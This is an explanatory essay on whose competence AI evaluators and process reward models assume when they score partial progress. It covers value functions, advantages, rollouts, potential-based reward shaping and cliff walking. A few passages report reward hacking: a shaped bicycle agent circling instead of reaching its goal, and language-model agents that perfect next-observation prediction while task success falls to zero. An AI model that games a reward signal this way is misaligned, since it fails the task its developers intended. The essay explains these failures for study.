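# Whose competence an AI evaluator assumes when it scores partial progress

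## Why a score for unfinished work depends on who finishes it

AI systems now attempt tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, such as a long proof, a change to a large program, or an expense claim that runs through several websites. Success or failure is clear only at the end, which is late for anyone who wants to train, steer or stop the system. Developers therefore use evaluators that score the work while it is under way. An evaluator, or judge, can be a person, a chess engine, a model built to give scores, or a language model with a written prompt. The system being scored is called the learner because it often trains on the scores.

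A score for unfinished work is usually a forecast. Calling a proof 70% done is useful mainly for predicting how it is likely to turn out, which depends on who writes the rest. A half-written proof that a professional would complete in an hour may leave a student stuck. Two evaluators can agree on every fact about the work so far and still give different scores because they assume different finishers.

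### Two moves, three players

Suppose a task ends in either success or failure, and the player has two valid first moves. One leads to A, where the way forward is slow but obvious. The other leads to B, a clever but fragile position where a careful player almost always succeeds but a single mistake ruins the attempt. The table gives each player's chance of success from each point. A move's progress is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it.

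| Who finishes | Chance at the start | Chance from A | Chance from B | Progress, move to A | Progress, move to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Strong player | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Perfect player | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The novice picks each move half the time, so its chance at the start is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30. The strong player's 0.95 implies that it picks B five times in eight.

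Four evaluators can score moves A and B differently without any of them being mistaken. One that assumes the novice will finish scores A higher, one that assumes the strong player will finish scores B higher, and one that assumes the perfect player will finish scores them the same. An evaluator that judges only correctness also scores them the same, because both moves are valid and it doesn't forecast the outcome.

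The choice matters when someone acts on the score. Suppose the novice trains on the strong player's numbers and learns to move to B every time. Its success rate falls from 0.30 to 0.10, unless it also learns to handle B during training. Much of the disagreement over how to score partial work is about whether the learner will pick up that skill.

### Value, advantage and rollouts

The formal version of the example comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a learner acts, receives a reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. A state $s$ is the situation reached so far. A policy $\pi$, or way of playing, gives the probability of each next action in each state. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) apply these terms to language models that reason in writing. They treat the problem plus the steps written so far as the state, and the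 next step as the action.

Let $R$ be the final result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The value of a state under a policy is the expected result if that policy acts from there to the end:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

With a result of 1 or 0, this is simply the chance of success. The value of an action, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the same quantity when the player first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The two fit together as an average over the policy's own choices:

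$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

For the novice, $Q^{\pi}$ is 0.50 for the move to A and 0.10 for the move to B, so $V^{\pi}$ at the start is their average, 0.30. The superscript $\pi$ is the continuation policy, the one the evaluator assumes will act from the scored state until the task ends.

Optimal value replaces that policy with the best one available in each state:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s), \qquad Q^{*}(s,a) = \max_{\pi} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

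These are the perfect player's numbers, all equal to 1 in the example. Progress has a formal name too, the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

A player's advantages always average to zero when each move is weighted by how often the player makes it. The novice makes the +0.20 and −0.20 moves equally often, so they cancel. The strong player makes the +0.03 move five times for every three times it makes the −0.05 move, so these cancel too. An advantage therefore compares a step with what the same player usually achieves from the same state, so a step that is progress for one player can be a setback for another.

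Ranking by value and ranking by advantage can also give different results about which work deserves more effort. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a search procedure compares a step from a promising state that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 with a step from a weaker state that raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the first step and discards the second, because value combines the merit of the step with that of the state it started from.

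Outside toy examples, nobody can read $V^{\pi}$ directly off a state, so it is usually estimated with rollouts, in which the policy finishes the task from that state many times and each outcome is recorded. If the novice plays on from A a hundred times, it should succeed about fifty times. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of turning $K$ rollouts into a label. The soft estimate is the share that succeed, and the hard estimate is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

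The difference changes who is assumed to finish the work. With eight rollouts, the novice gets a hard label of 1 from A with probability $1 - 0.5^8$, or 0.996, and from B with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or 0.57. These are the chances of a novice who has eight attempts and a helper who can spot the good one, which is a much stronger finisher than the novice alone. The novice alone is five times as likely to succeed from A as from B, but less than twice as likely with the extra attempts and the helper.

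### The evaluators and their uses

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Sources differ on what the step score measures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a process reward model as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct", which are different properties. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, score the correctness of steps and add in a footnote that other work uses the name for models that forecast eventual success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the name in that second sense, defining the score as the probability that the final answer is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. At the fork between A and B, an accurate model of the first kind gives both options the same score, while an accurate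 model of the second kind scores each by how likely the policy behind its labels is to reach a correct answer from there.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) defines a language-model judge as a language model that evaluates another model's output, typically with criteria or a rubric. The judge may need no special training, since its instructions can go in its prompt.

Scores from both kinds of evaluator, and from simpler checklists, are used in training, search, benchmarks and supervision. In training, they give a learner credit for part of a task. *ProCredit* (2026) uses a checklist to score agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). It measures progress as the fraction of acceptance checks that the current state passes. In its worked example, reading a list leaves progress at zero, while changing a time and disabling an entry called Gym each pass one check.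 The final reward is zero because an entry called Work stays enabled, even though the agent earned partial credit for the earlier steps.

Search uses the scores to decide which unfinished attempts to continue. In beam search, a model proposes several next steps for each of a few partial solutions, an evaluator scores the results, and only the best few are kept for the next round. The absolute scores matter little as long as the order is right, but the order can also depend on who finishes. In the two-move example, a search that keeps only one option would keep A if it used the novice's scores and B if it used the strong player's.

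Benchmarks report partial scores because full completion can be too coarse a measure for long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and it checks the final state of each against an average of 27.25 checkpoints. In its June 2026 results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. The leaderboard site Steel.dev now lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and a completion rate of 41.7%, from a run with modified tasks and grading. The checkpoints run after the agent stops, so the partial score measures the work it left behind. How useful that work is depends on who continues it. It is valuable to a person who can spot the missing step in a minute, but may not be to a second agent that would miss the same step.

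In supervision, the score is used to decide whether the learner should continue. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, estimate a language model's own chance of ending with a correct answer while it is still writing. When that chance falls below the value of a fallback, such as a human expert or a more capable model, the system stops the model and hands the problem over. On a set of olympiad problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered every problem. When this rule withheld 90% of its answers, 64% of the rest were right, compared with 34% for the earlier methods tested.

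That rule has to use the learner's own value. If the fallback is worth 0.40, the novice should continue from A, where its value is 0.50, and hand over at B, where its value is 0.10. A supervisor who used the strong player's values would let the novice continue from both.

### Four answers

Researchers and engineers have, in effect, given four answers to the question of whose competence the score should assume.

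1. Score by the best possible play: a state is worth $V^{*}$, what a perfect player would get from it.
2. Score by the learner's own future play: a state is worth $V^{\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the learner as it now is.
3. Score by another policy's chance of finishing: a state is worth $V^{\mu}$, where $\mu$ is some other player, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover policy.
4. Score by the correctness of the step, whoever finishes: a valid step earns the same mark whatever happens next.

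The fourth answer, unlike the other three, is that the score should not depend on who finishes the work. Xie and colleagues hold that correctness is intrinsic to the reasoning, and they consider a rollout label noisy if it changes with the model doing the rollouts. A strong model can reach the right answer despite a bad step, which makes the step look good, and a weak model can fail after a good step, which makes it look bad. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) similarly defines an error as a step whose conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before.

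Setlur and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a learner may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer, so the reward should measure how much a step changes the chance of reaching it. The two papers partly address different goals. An evaluator looking for errors should not mark a valid step as wrong just because the novice goes on to lose, but a trainer who wants the novice to win soon has good reason to care about that loss.

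Checklists like those in *ProCredit* and *OSWorld 2.0* are closest to the fourth answer, since a check passes or fails regardless of who acts next. They go beyond judging validity by also counting how much is finished. But that count doesn't predict whether a learner will finish, because it can pass most of the checks and still be stuck on the one it cannot do.

### Assumptions that nobody chose

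An evaluator can assume a particular finisher without anyone having chosen it, for example through its training labels. To build their first set of labels, Xie and colleagues had a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters finish each partial solution eight times, and used the hard estimate. They later tested evaluators trained on the original labels and on corrected versions by having them choose among answers from a different, general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters, but the scores don't show that the model had changed.

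Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, took partial solutions from several language models, let each model finish its own work many times, and compared the success rates with the scores from existing process reward models. The scores were often too high, most clearly for weaker models and for hard problems unlike the evaluators' training data. Park and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the chance of success depends on which model continues, and the evaluator does not receive this information as input. Overconfidence on hard problems could have other causes, such as unfamiliarity, but one would expect inflated scores for weaker models from an evaluator that gives the same score whoever finishes. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, still describe process reward models as often poorly calibrated and too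 optimistic.

Park and colleagues also give a formula that puts a price on the error. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability $C$ is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

The novice needs 4 attempts from A and 22 from B to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator that assumed the novice had the strong player's 0.98 chance of success from B would plan for only one attempt, which would have a 90% chance of failing.

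The wording of a prompt can also determine whose ability a score is based on. In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-4 played the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After each step, GPT-4 also judged whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Because the question was whether any winning continuation existed, it called for a score based on best possible play. If the question had been how likely GPT-4 was to reach 24 from there, it would have called for a score based on GPT-4's own ability.

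The judge's own skill can then make the score differ from what the prompt specifies. GPT-4 judged positions by trying a few combinations, such as 5 + 5 + 14 = 24, and by rough estimates, such as that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24. If it misses the winning line in a position, it will not rate that position "sure", even though a perfect player would win from it. GPT-4's scores only approximated best play, but they were good enough for search to solve 74% of the games, compared with 4% for step-by-step reasoning without search.

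*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that how well a language model performs a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task. It also cites evidence that such judges often follow their own reading of the criteria instead of the one in the prompt. A developer who writes "score this for a novice" may therefore still get a score that assumes someone with a different level of skill will finish the work.

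## Scoring by the best possible play

The optimal value $V^*$ is a perfect player's expected result from a given state. It depends only on the task, so a correct $V^*$ label stays correct as the learner changes, and it puts different learners on the same scale. The learner's own value $V^{\pi}$ changes whenever training changes the learner, so labels collected earlier in training describe an older version of it.

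Optimal value also measures what is possible from a state rather than what a particular player will do from there. Suppose a beginner at chess finds a sound sacrifice, then loses the game three moves later by overlooking a check. Beginners often lose after such sacrifices, so a score based on the beginner's own chance of winning may penalize the sacrifice, and a beginner who trains on that score may stop playing sacrifices before learning how to follow them up. Under $V^*$, the position remains a win until the beginner overlooks the check, so the entire drop in score is assigned to that move.

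### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

The mathematical case for $V^*$ comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards along the way for a learner that would otherwise get none until the end. Careless shaping can ruin a task, as Klassen shows in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) with the example of a bicycle on a row of positions leading to a goal. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1. The bicycle then earns more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a more complicated bicycle task. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

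Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to bonuses of the wrong form. The right form starts from a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number. When the learner moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less. When $\gamma$ is 1, all rewards count equally, and a move to a state of higher potential earns a bonus that is cancelled by an equal penalty for the move back.

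To see why this is safe, take an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ and earns rewards $r_0, \ldots, r_{T-1}$. Its ordinary total, or return, is $G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$. With shaping, the return becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
G' &= \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\, r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \,\right] \\
&= G + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t}\,\Phi(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t) \\
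&= G + \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)
\end{aligned}
$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last is added when the learner arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also uses this cancellation, called telescoping, to prove the result. If the potential of every final state is zero, the shaped return is $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$. No policy can influence the state it starts from, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and doesn't change which policies are best.

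The same sum, started from any later state, gives the values under a policy $\pi$:

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$$

Klassen points out that these identities hold for any policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. Subtracting one identity from the other cancels $\Phi$, so shaping leaves the advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ unchanged.

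*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem's converse: a bonus attached to single moves must have the potential form to preserve the best policies for any task rewards and transitions. The paper also corrects the common overstatement that a loop earns no shaping reward. Single moves around a loop can earn positive bonuses, but the cancellation prevents a policy from raising its total by looping.

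### Optimal value as the potential

Any potential is safe, then, but some help more than others. Suppose the designer sets $\Phi = V^*$ in a deterministic task, one in which an action always leads to the same next state. The shaped reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - \max_{b} Q^*(s,b) \le 0$$

The first two terms define $Q^*(s,a)$, and $V^*(s)$ is the value of the best action available. The best action therefore earns 0 and every other action earns less. A learner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward plays perfectly.

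In the bicycle example, the optimal value is 100 one move from the goal, 99 two moves away, and so on. The table gives the reward for each kind of move before the final one.

| Reward scheme | Move towards the goal | Move away | Forward and back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus of 3 for moving forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Potential that rises by 3 per place | +2 | −4 | −2 |
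| Potential equal to $V^*$ | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Under the original rewards, a learner that looks one step ahead can't tell a step forward from a step back. Both potentials fix that and leave the penalty for a loop at 2. On a straight road, the simple potential does as well as $V^*$. In a maze, the correct path sometimes leads away from the goal, so a potential based on straight-line distance would mislead such a learner, but $V^*$ would not.

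In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) prove the general version, in which chance may affect the next state and the result holds on average. They call the potential $\Phi = V^*$ optimal for credit assignment, which means working out which actions in a long attempt deserve credit or blame. With this potential, the learner can penalise a bad action immediately, without waiting to see whether anything good comes of it.

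The cancellation also makes the step scores useful for diagnosis. In a deterministic task, they add up to the attempt's shortfall from perfect play, since $G' = G - V^*(s_0)$. If such a task can only be won or lost and there is no discount, then in a failed attempt at a winnable one, the step that made winning impossible scores −1 and every other step scores 0.

### Grading evaluators against a strong player

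Developers usually check whether scores have this property by training a learner on them and seeing how well it does. This is expensive, and the result reflects the quality of the training set-up as well as the quality of the scores. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) avoids training by measuring whether a scoring method ranks the possible actions in a state in the same order as the Q-values of a strong reference policy.

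The study tested 21 scoring methods from seven families in four environments with six open-weight language models, running more than 1,200 evaluations. The methods included the model's own confidence, the similarity between numerical representations of states, and self-distillation, in which a model provides its own training signal. Simple prompting, in which a language model is just asked to score the step, consistently beat the recent methods from the literature. This result held across model sizes, environments and types of observation, and methods from the same family tended to perform alike. *SignalBench*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, reports the same main finding based on correlations with the reference policy's values.

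QVal's measure assumes that a strong player will finish the task. A method that perfectly predicted the novice's results would rank A above B in the earlier two-move example and score lower for it, because the strong player does better from B. Unlike a perfect policy, the strong reference policy makes some mistakes, so its Q-values separate moves that $Q^*$ would tie, depending on where this player tends to go wrong.

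The success of prompting therefore means that asking language models directly produces rankings closer to a strong player's than the other methods do. Some of the losing methods may have been measuring something else. A model's confidence, for example, could reflect that model's own chance of success, and a ranking based on it could be accurate for a weak model and still score badly on QVal. QVal deliberately does not test whether prompted scores are also the best ones to train on.

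*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Liu, 2026) suggests that a general-purpose model's judgements can at least be good ones. Liu asked a model with no special training as a scorer one yes/no question per step, and added the standardised answers to the learner's advantage. With a learner of 1.5 billion parameters, this raised success by more than twenty points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by more than ten on WebShop, a set of shopping tasks. The baseline was GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task and here gave every step of an attempt equal credit. The shaping theorem doesn't cover Liu's method, because the answers are added directly and not as differences in potential. The gains also don't show whose competence the scorer assumed.

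### Ties, and values that nobody has

A perfect player can recover from almost any reversible mistake. If a theorem is provable and the writer may cross lines out, a blank page and a half-written proof full of false starts both have an optimal value, $V^*$, of 1. In such a task $V^*$ gives every step the same score until the deadline, so a search procedure can't use it to choose between steps.

The usual way to break the tie is to score quicker solutions higher. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a certain win ten steps away is worth about 0.90 and one forty steps away about 0.67. The bicycle's penalty of 1 per move works the same way. The highest score then goes to whatever is quickest for a perfect player, which may be a short sequence of moves that hardly anyone else would find. Where time doesn't matter, the tie may be the right answer. For example, someone who only wants to know whether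 the last move spoiled anything doesn't need the harmless moves ranked.

In practice, developers rarely know $V^*$. If they knew it for every state and could predict where each action leads, they would already know how to play perfectly. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), which studies how a searcher should track a smell to its source, argues that the optimal value is the best potential for speeding up the computation. It also notes that the computation would be unnecessary if the optimal value were already known, so it uses an inspired guess instead.

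Guesses can be quite crude. Ng and colleagues tried some in a grid world, where an attempted move goes the right way with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The learner should make roughly 0.8 squares of progress per move, so they estimated the value of a state as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. A square 12 steps away gets −15. In a harder version the learner had to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, which makes five subgoals. If $n$ of them are done and $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal, the potential was

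$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

After two flags, this equals $-t/2$. It is close to a checklist score, used to estimate how far a good player still has to go.

Other researchers use a machine to estimate the potential. Zou and colleagues learn a potential from a family of similar tasks and apply it to new ones, and they report much more efficient learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text to help build the potential, and keeps improving the potential during training. The theorem allows this because it also holds for potentials that change over time.

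*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* goes further and argues that developers of language-model agents can already compute the optimal advantage. They divide the probability that a model trained by reinforcement learning gives to an action by the probability that the reference model gives it, then take the logarithm. Identities like this normally assume that training has reached the exact optimum of its objective, which usually includes a penalty for straying from the reference model. When a real model falls short of that optimum, the ratio probably reflects what the model has learned so far as much as it reflects perfect play.

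The harm from a wrong estimate of $V^*$ depends on how the score is used. In training, the theorem means that a wrong potential can waste time but can't change which policy is best, because the potentials cancel when the rewards of a whole attempt are added up. A search procedure that keeps the highest-scoring state doesn't add up rewards this way, and neither does a supervisor deciding whether to step in, so an error in the estimate can lead either one to the wrong choice.

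### Winning positions that the learner cannot win

Even an exact $V^*$ gives full marks to states from which a weak learner can't reliably succeed. Examples are the novice at B and a walker who sometimes stumbles while taking the shortest path, along the edge of a cliff. Better estimates don't help, because the score is already correct for a perfect player.

The shaping theorem guarantees that adding $V^*$ never changes the best policy, but that doesn't show that shaping is harmless to a weak learner. Many learners never reach the best policy, because the budget runs out or the model is too small to play perfectly. Shaping also preserves the order of the weak policies, so one that wins more often than another still has the higher shaped return. But that order doesn't determine which of them the learner will have reached when training ends.

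The theorem also does not favour $V^*$, because it holds for any potential, including the learner's own value function. With $\Phi = V^{\pi}$, the same algebra makes the average shaped reward for a step equal to $A^{\pi}(s,a)$, the step's advantage under the learner's current policy. Both potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, but they can steer a novice in opposite directions during learning.

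Whether $V^*$ misleads a weak learner depends on how far ahead the learner counts rewards. If it adds up shaped rewards to the end of each attempt, the potentials cancel and its advantages are the same as without shaping, so on average the novice still learns that A is better for it. If it uses only the immediate score, it has no preference between two winning moves, even though it may fail to win after one of them. Both the well-known benefit of $V^*$, that one step of foresight is enough, and the risk of being misled apply to this second kind of learner. The risk disappears if the learner masters every state it reaches.

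*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects them with experience, adding a potential to the rewards has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the starting estimates. Shaping with $V^*$ thus amounts to giving a beginner a perfect player's evaluation of every position and leaving the rest to training. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the speed of learning can vary with the potential. Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't automatically extend to large neural networks, which most current learners are.

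What the learner gets to try also matters. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) analyses learners that explore by making occasional random changes to their current best policy. Such a learner mostly sees states close to the ones it already visits, and in the worst case the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. For small finite tasks, the quantity that governs this number depends on differences between policies' returns and on how often each policy reaches each state. Potential-based shaping changes neither, so it doesn't improve the guarantee. Shaping may still help in a given task, but the analysis doesn't guarantee that a weak learner will find the skill that turns a won position into a win.

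Practical training methods can depart further from the theory. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents trained with GRPO on ALFWorld, with an added potential-based reward for predicting their next observation. In every run, with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, prediction became almost perfect while task success fell to about zero, and the agents used up the whole time limit. The potential measured prediction rather than $V^*$, so the result isn't evidence against best-play scores themselves, but it does show that training can collapse even with a potential-based reward.

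Some researchers have concluded that the reward should adapt to the learner. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) judges a reward by how much training on it will improve the learner's current policy, and reports good results on two navigation tasks. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the idea to a task in which an agent must fetch a key before going to a goal. Three learners with different starting policies each get their own rewards, which change as training goes on. The score then takes account of what the learner can do now, but it loses the fixed scale that makes $V^*$ attractive.

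## Scoring by what the learner itself will do next

A score can account for a weak learner directly by assuming that the learner itself will finish the work. The score of a state is then $V^{\pi}$, which includes the effects of the learner's bad habits and slips and is the only score that forecasts the result this learner will get.

Anyone deciding whether to let a learner continue needs that forecast. Davidov and colleagues study a rule that stops a language model when the model's own value falls below the value of the fallback. They prove that, if the values are exact, a model with the rule does at least as well on average as both the same model without it and a system that sends every problem to the fallback. The proof doesn't assume that the model is competent, because the rule stops it only where the fallback would do better than this model would have done. The guarantee fails if the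 rule uses $V^*$ instead of the model's own value.

In tests, a small network estimated the value from the language model's internal activations. Qwen2.5 got 43% of a set of olympiad problems right. When the rule withheld 90% of its answers, 91% of the rest were right, compared with 75% for the best earlier method.

Even here, "the learner" needs a careful definition, because a model that can stop later does slightly better than one that must continue to the end. The rule uses the second model's value, so it can stop an attempt that was worth continuing for a few more steps. Its guarantee relative to a simpler rule that checks only once, at a fixed point, therefore requires that attempts with low values don't recover before that point.

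### A walk along a cliff

Cliff walking, a standard textbook exercise, shows how what a learner learns depends on who it assumes will finish the task. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, as in Weatherwax's program *LEARN_CW_Script* (2007). A walker starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move scores −1, but a step onto a cliff square scores −100 and sends the walker back to the start. Rewards are not discounted over time.

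Ninety percent of the time, the walker makes the move it currently rates best. The other 10% of the time, it picks one of the four directions at random, so it moves in any particular wrong direction 2.5% of the time.

Two learning methods can train this walker. Both keep a table of Q-values and correct an entry after each move, where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\alpha$ the size of the correction. Q-learning uses the rule

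$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

and SARSA uses

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $a'$ is the walker's actual next move, which may be random. SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. It differs from Q-learning in a single term. Q-learning uses the best next move and so estimates $Q^*$, while SARSA uses the walker's own next move and so estimates $Q^{\pi}$.

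Suppose the walker has just reached a square on the edge, eight moves from the goal, and its table already holds a perfect player's values. Moving forward is worth −8, and moving up or back is worth −10. Stepping off is worth −113, which is the penalty plus the 13 moves from the start to the goal. Q-learning passes back the best of these, −8. SARSA passes back, on average,

$$0.925 \times (-8) + 0.05 \times (-10) + 0.025 \times (-113) \approx -10.7$$

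The chance of a slip on this one square lowers the walker's expected score by 2.7. One row higher, on a square nine moves from the goal, it lowers the score by only about 0.1, from −9 to −9.1. The edge has ten squares like the first one, and their losses add up. The table compares three routes for a walker that heads back to its route after each random step.

| Route | Moves without slips | Total reward without slips | Average total with slips |
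| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the edge | 13 | −13 | about −52 |
| One row above the edge | 15 | −15 | about −21 |
| Along the top row | 17 | −17 | about −22 |

Q-learning learns the route along the edge, which is best for a walker that never slips. Because this walker sometimes slips, it falls on roughly one crossing in four. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and earns more reward during training, even though Q-learning estimates perfect play more accurately.

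If the random moves gradually fade to nothing, both methods end up with the route along the edge. Designers therefore have reason to prefer Q-learning's route if they plan to switch off the random moves after training, but should prefer SARSA's if the walker will always slip. Language models are closer to the second case because they usually still choose words partly at random in use, and training doesn't remove all of their mistakes.

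Moral philosophers disagree about the same choice in the case of Professor Procrastinate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith devised the original case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a variation in 1986. A student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor accepts and does the work, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, the student gets weaker comments elsewhere and a second-rate job. But if she accepts, she will in fact neglect the paper, and the student will get no job. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that she should decline, because they judge an option by what she would do after taking it. Possibilists hold that she should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to her. Critics of possibilism object that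 it can require an act that leads to the worst outcome, while critics of actualism object that it lets people off too easily. Some possibilists still think a friend who knows the professor's habits should advise her to decline.

### Estimating the learner's value with rollouts

In training, there is a mathematical reason to use the learner's own value. Let $J(\pi)$ be the learner's average result. The policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model raises $J$ fastest, is

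$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The update makes a step more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The formula uses the learner's own advantage because it is derived from asking how to improve the results of the learner's policy, not because anyone wanted to suit weak learners.

The difficulty is to estimate it. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, relies on a value network, a second model that learns to predict the final result of an unfinished attempt. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, checked such predictions on mathematics problems, using the average of 256 rollouts from each state as the true value. When the value network had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did about as well as chance for most of training. Their alternative, VinePPO, drops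 the value network and works as follows:

1. The learner writes a complete solution, which the program divides into steps.
2. From each point between steps, the current learner writes $K$ new endings, nine by default.
3. The share of correct endings is the estimated value of that point.
4. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every word fragment in the step gets that advantage.
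5. PPO updates the learner on the original solution and ignores the extra endings.

In symbols, if $\eta_1, \ldots, \eta_K$ are the endings from state $s_t$, then

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A(s_t,a_t) = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The method depends on being able to return easily to an earlier state. With text, the program only has to give the model the problem and the steps up to that point.

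The estimates are rough, with a standard error of about 0.17 for nine rollouts when the true value is 0.5. But they have no systematic error, so the errors average out over many solutions. They also take a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution needs about ninety extra rollouts. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and up to twice as long for one with 7 billion. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger, because it needed far fewer rounds. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy further.

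PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so the gain must come from the estimates. Both methods try to estimate $V^{\pi}$, the learner's own value, so the experiment shows that a good estimate of that value beats a poor one. It doesn't test the learner's value against that of any other policy.

Agents that act in a game or on a website are harder to rewind. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, avoids rewinding by running the current agent many times on the same tasks. When several attempts pass through the same state and action, their average result becomes the target for that pair. A process reward model learns to predict these targets, the agent trains on the model's scores, and the cycle repeats with the improved agent. Over three rounds of 10,000 rollouts each, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld's household tasks rose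 from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* for forecasting success in such tasks because steps are hard to mark as right or wrong. An agent that clicks the wrong button can often press "back" and lose almost nothing, so it is unclear what would count as an "incorrect" click. A necessary step can also take the agent away from the page it needs, as when it must log in before posting a comment. Xi and colleagues train their scorer to predict both $Q^{\pi}$, which they call promise, and its change from one step to the next, which they call progress.

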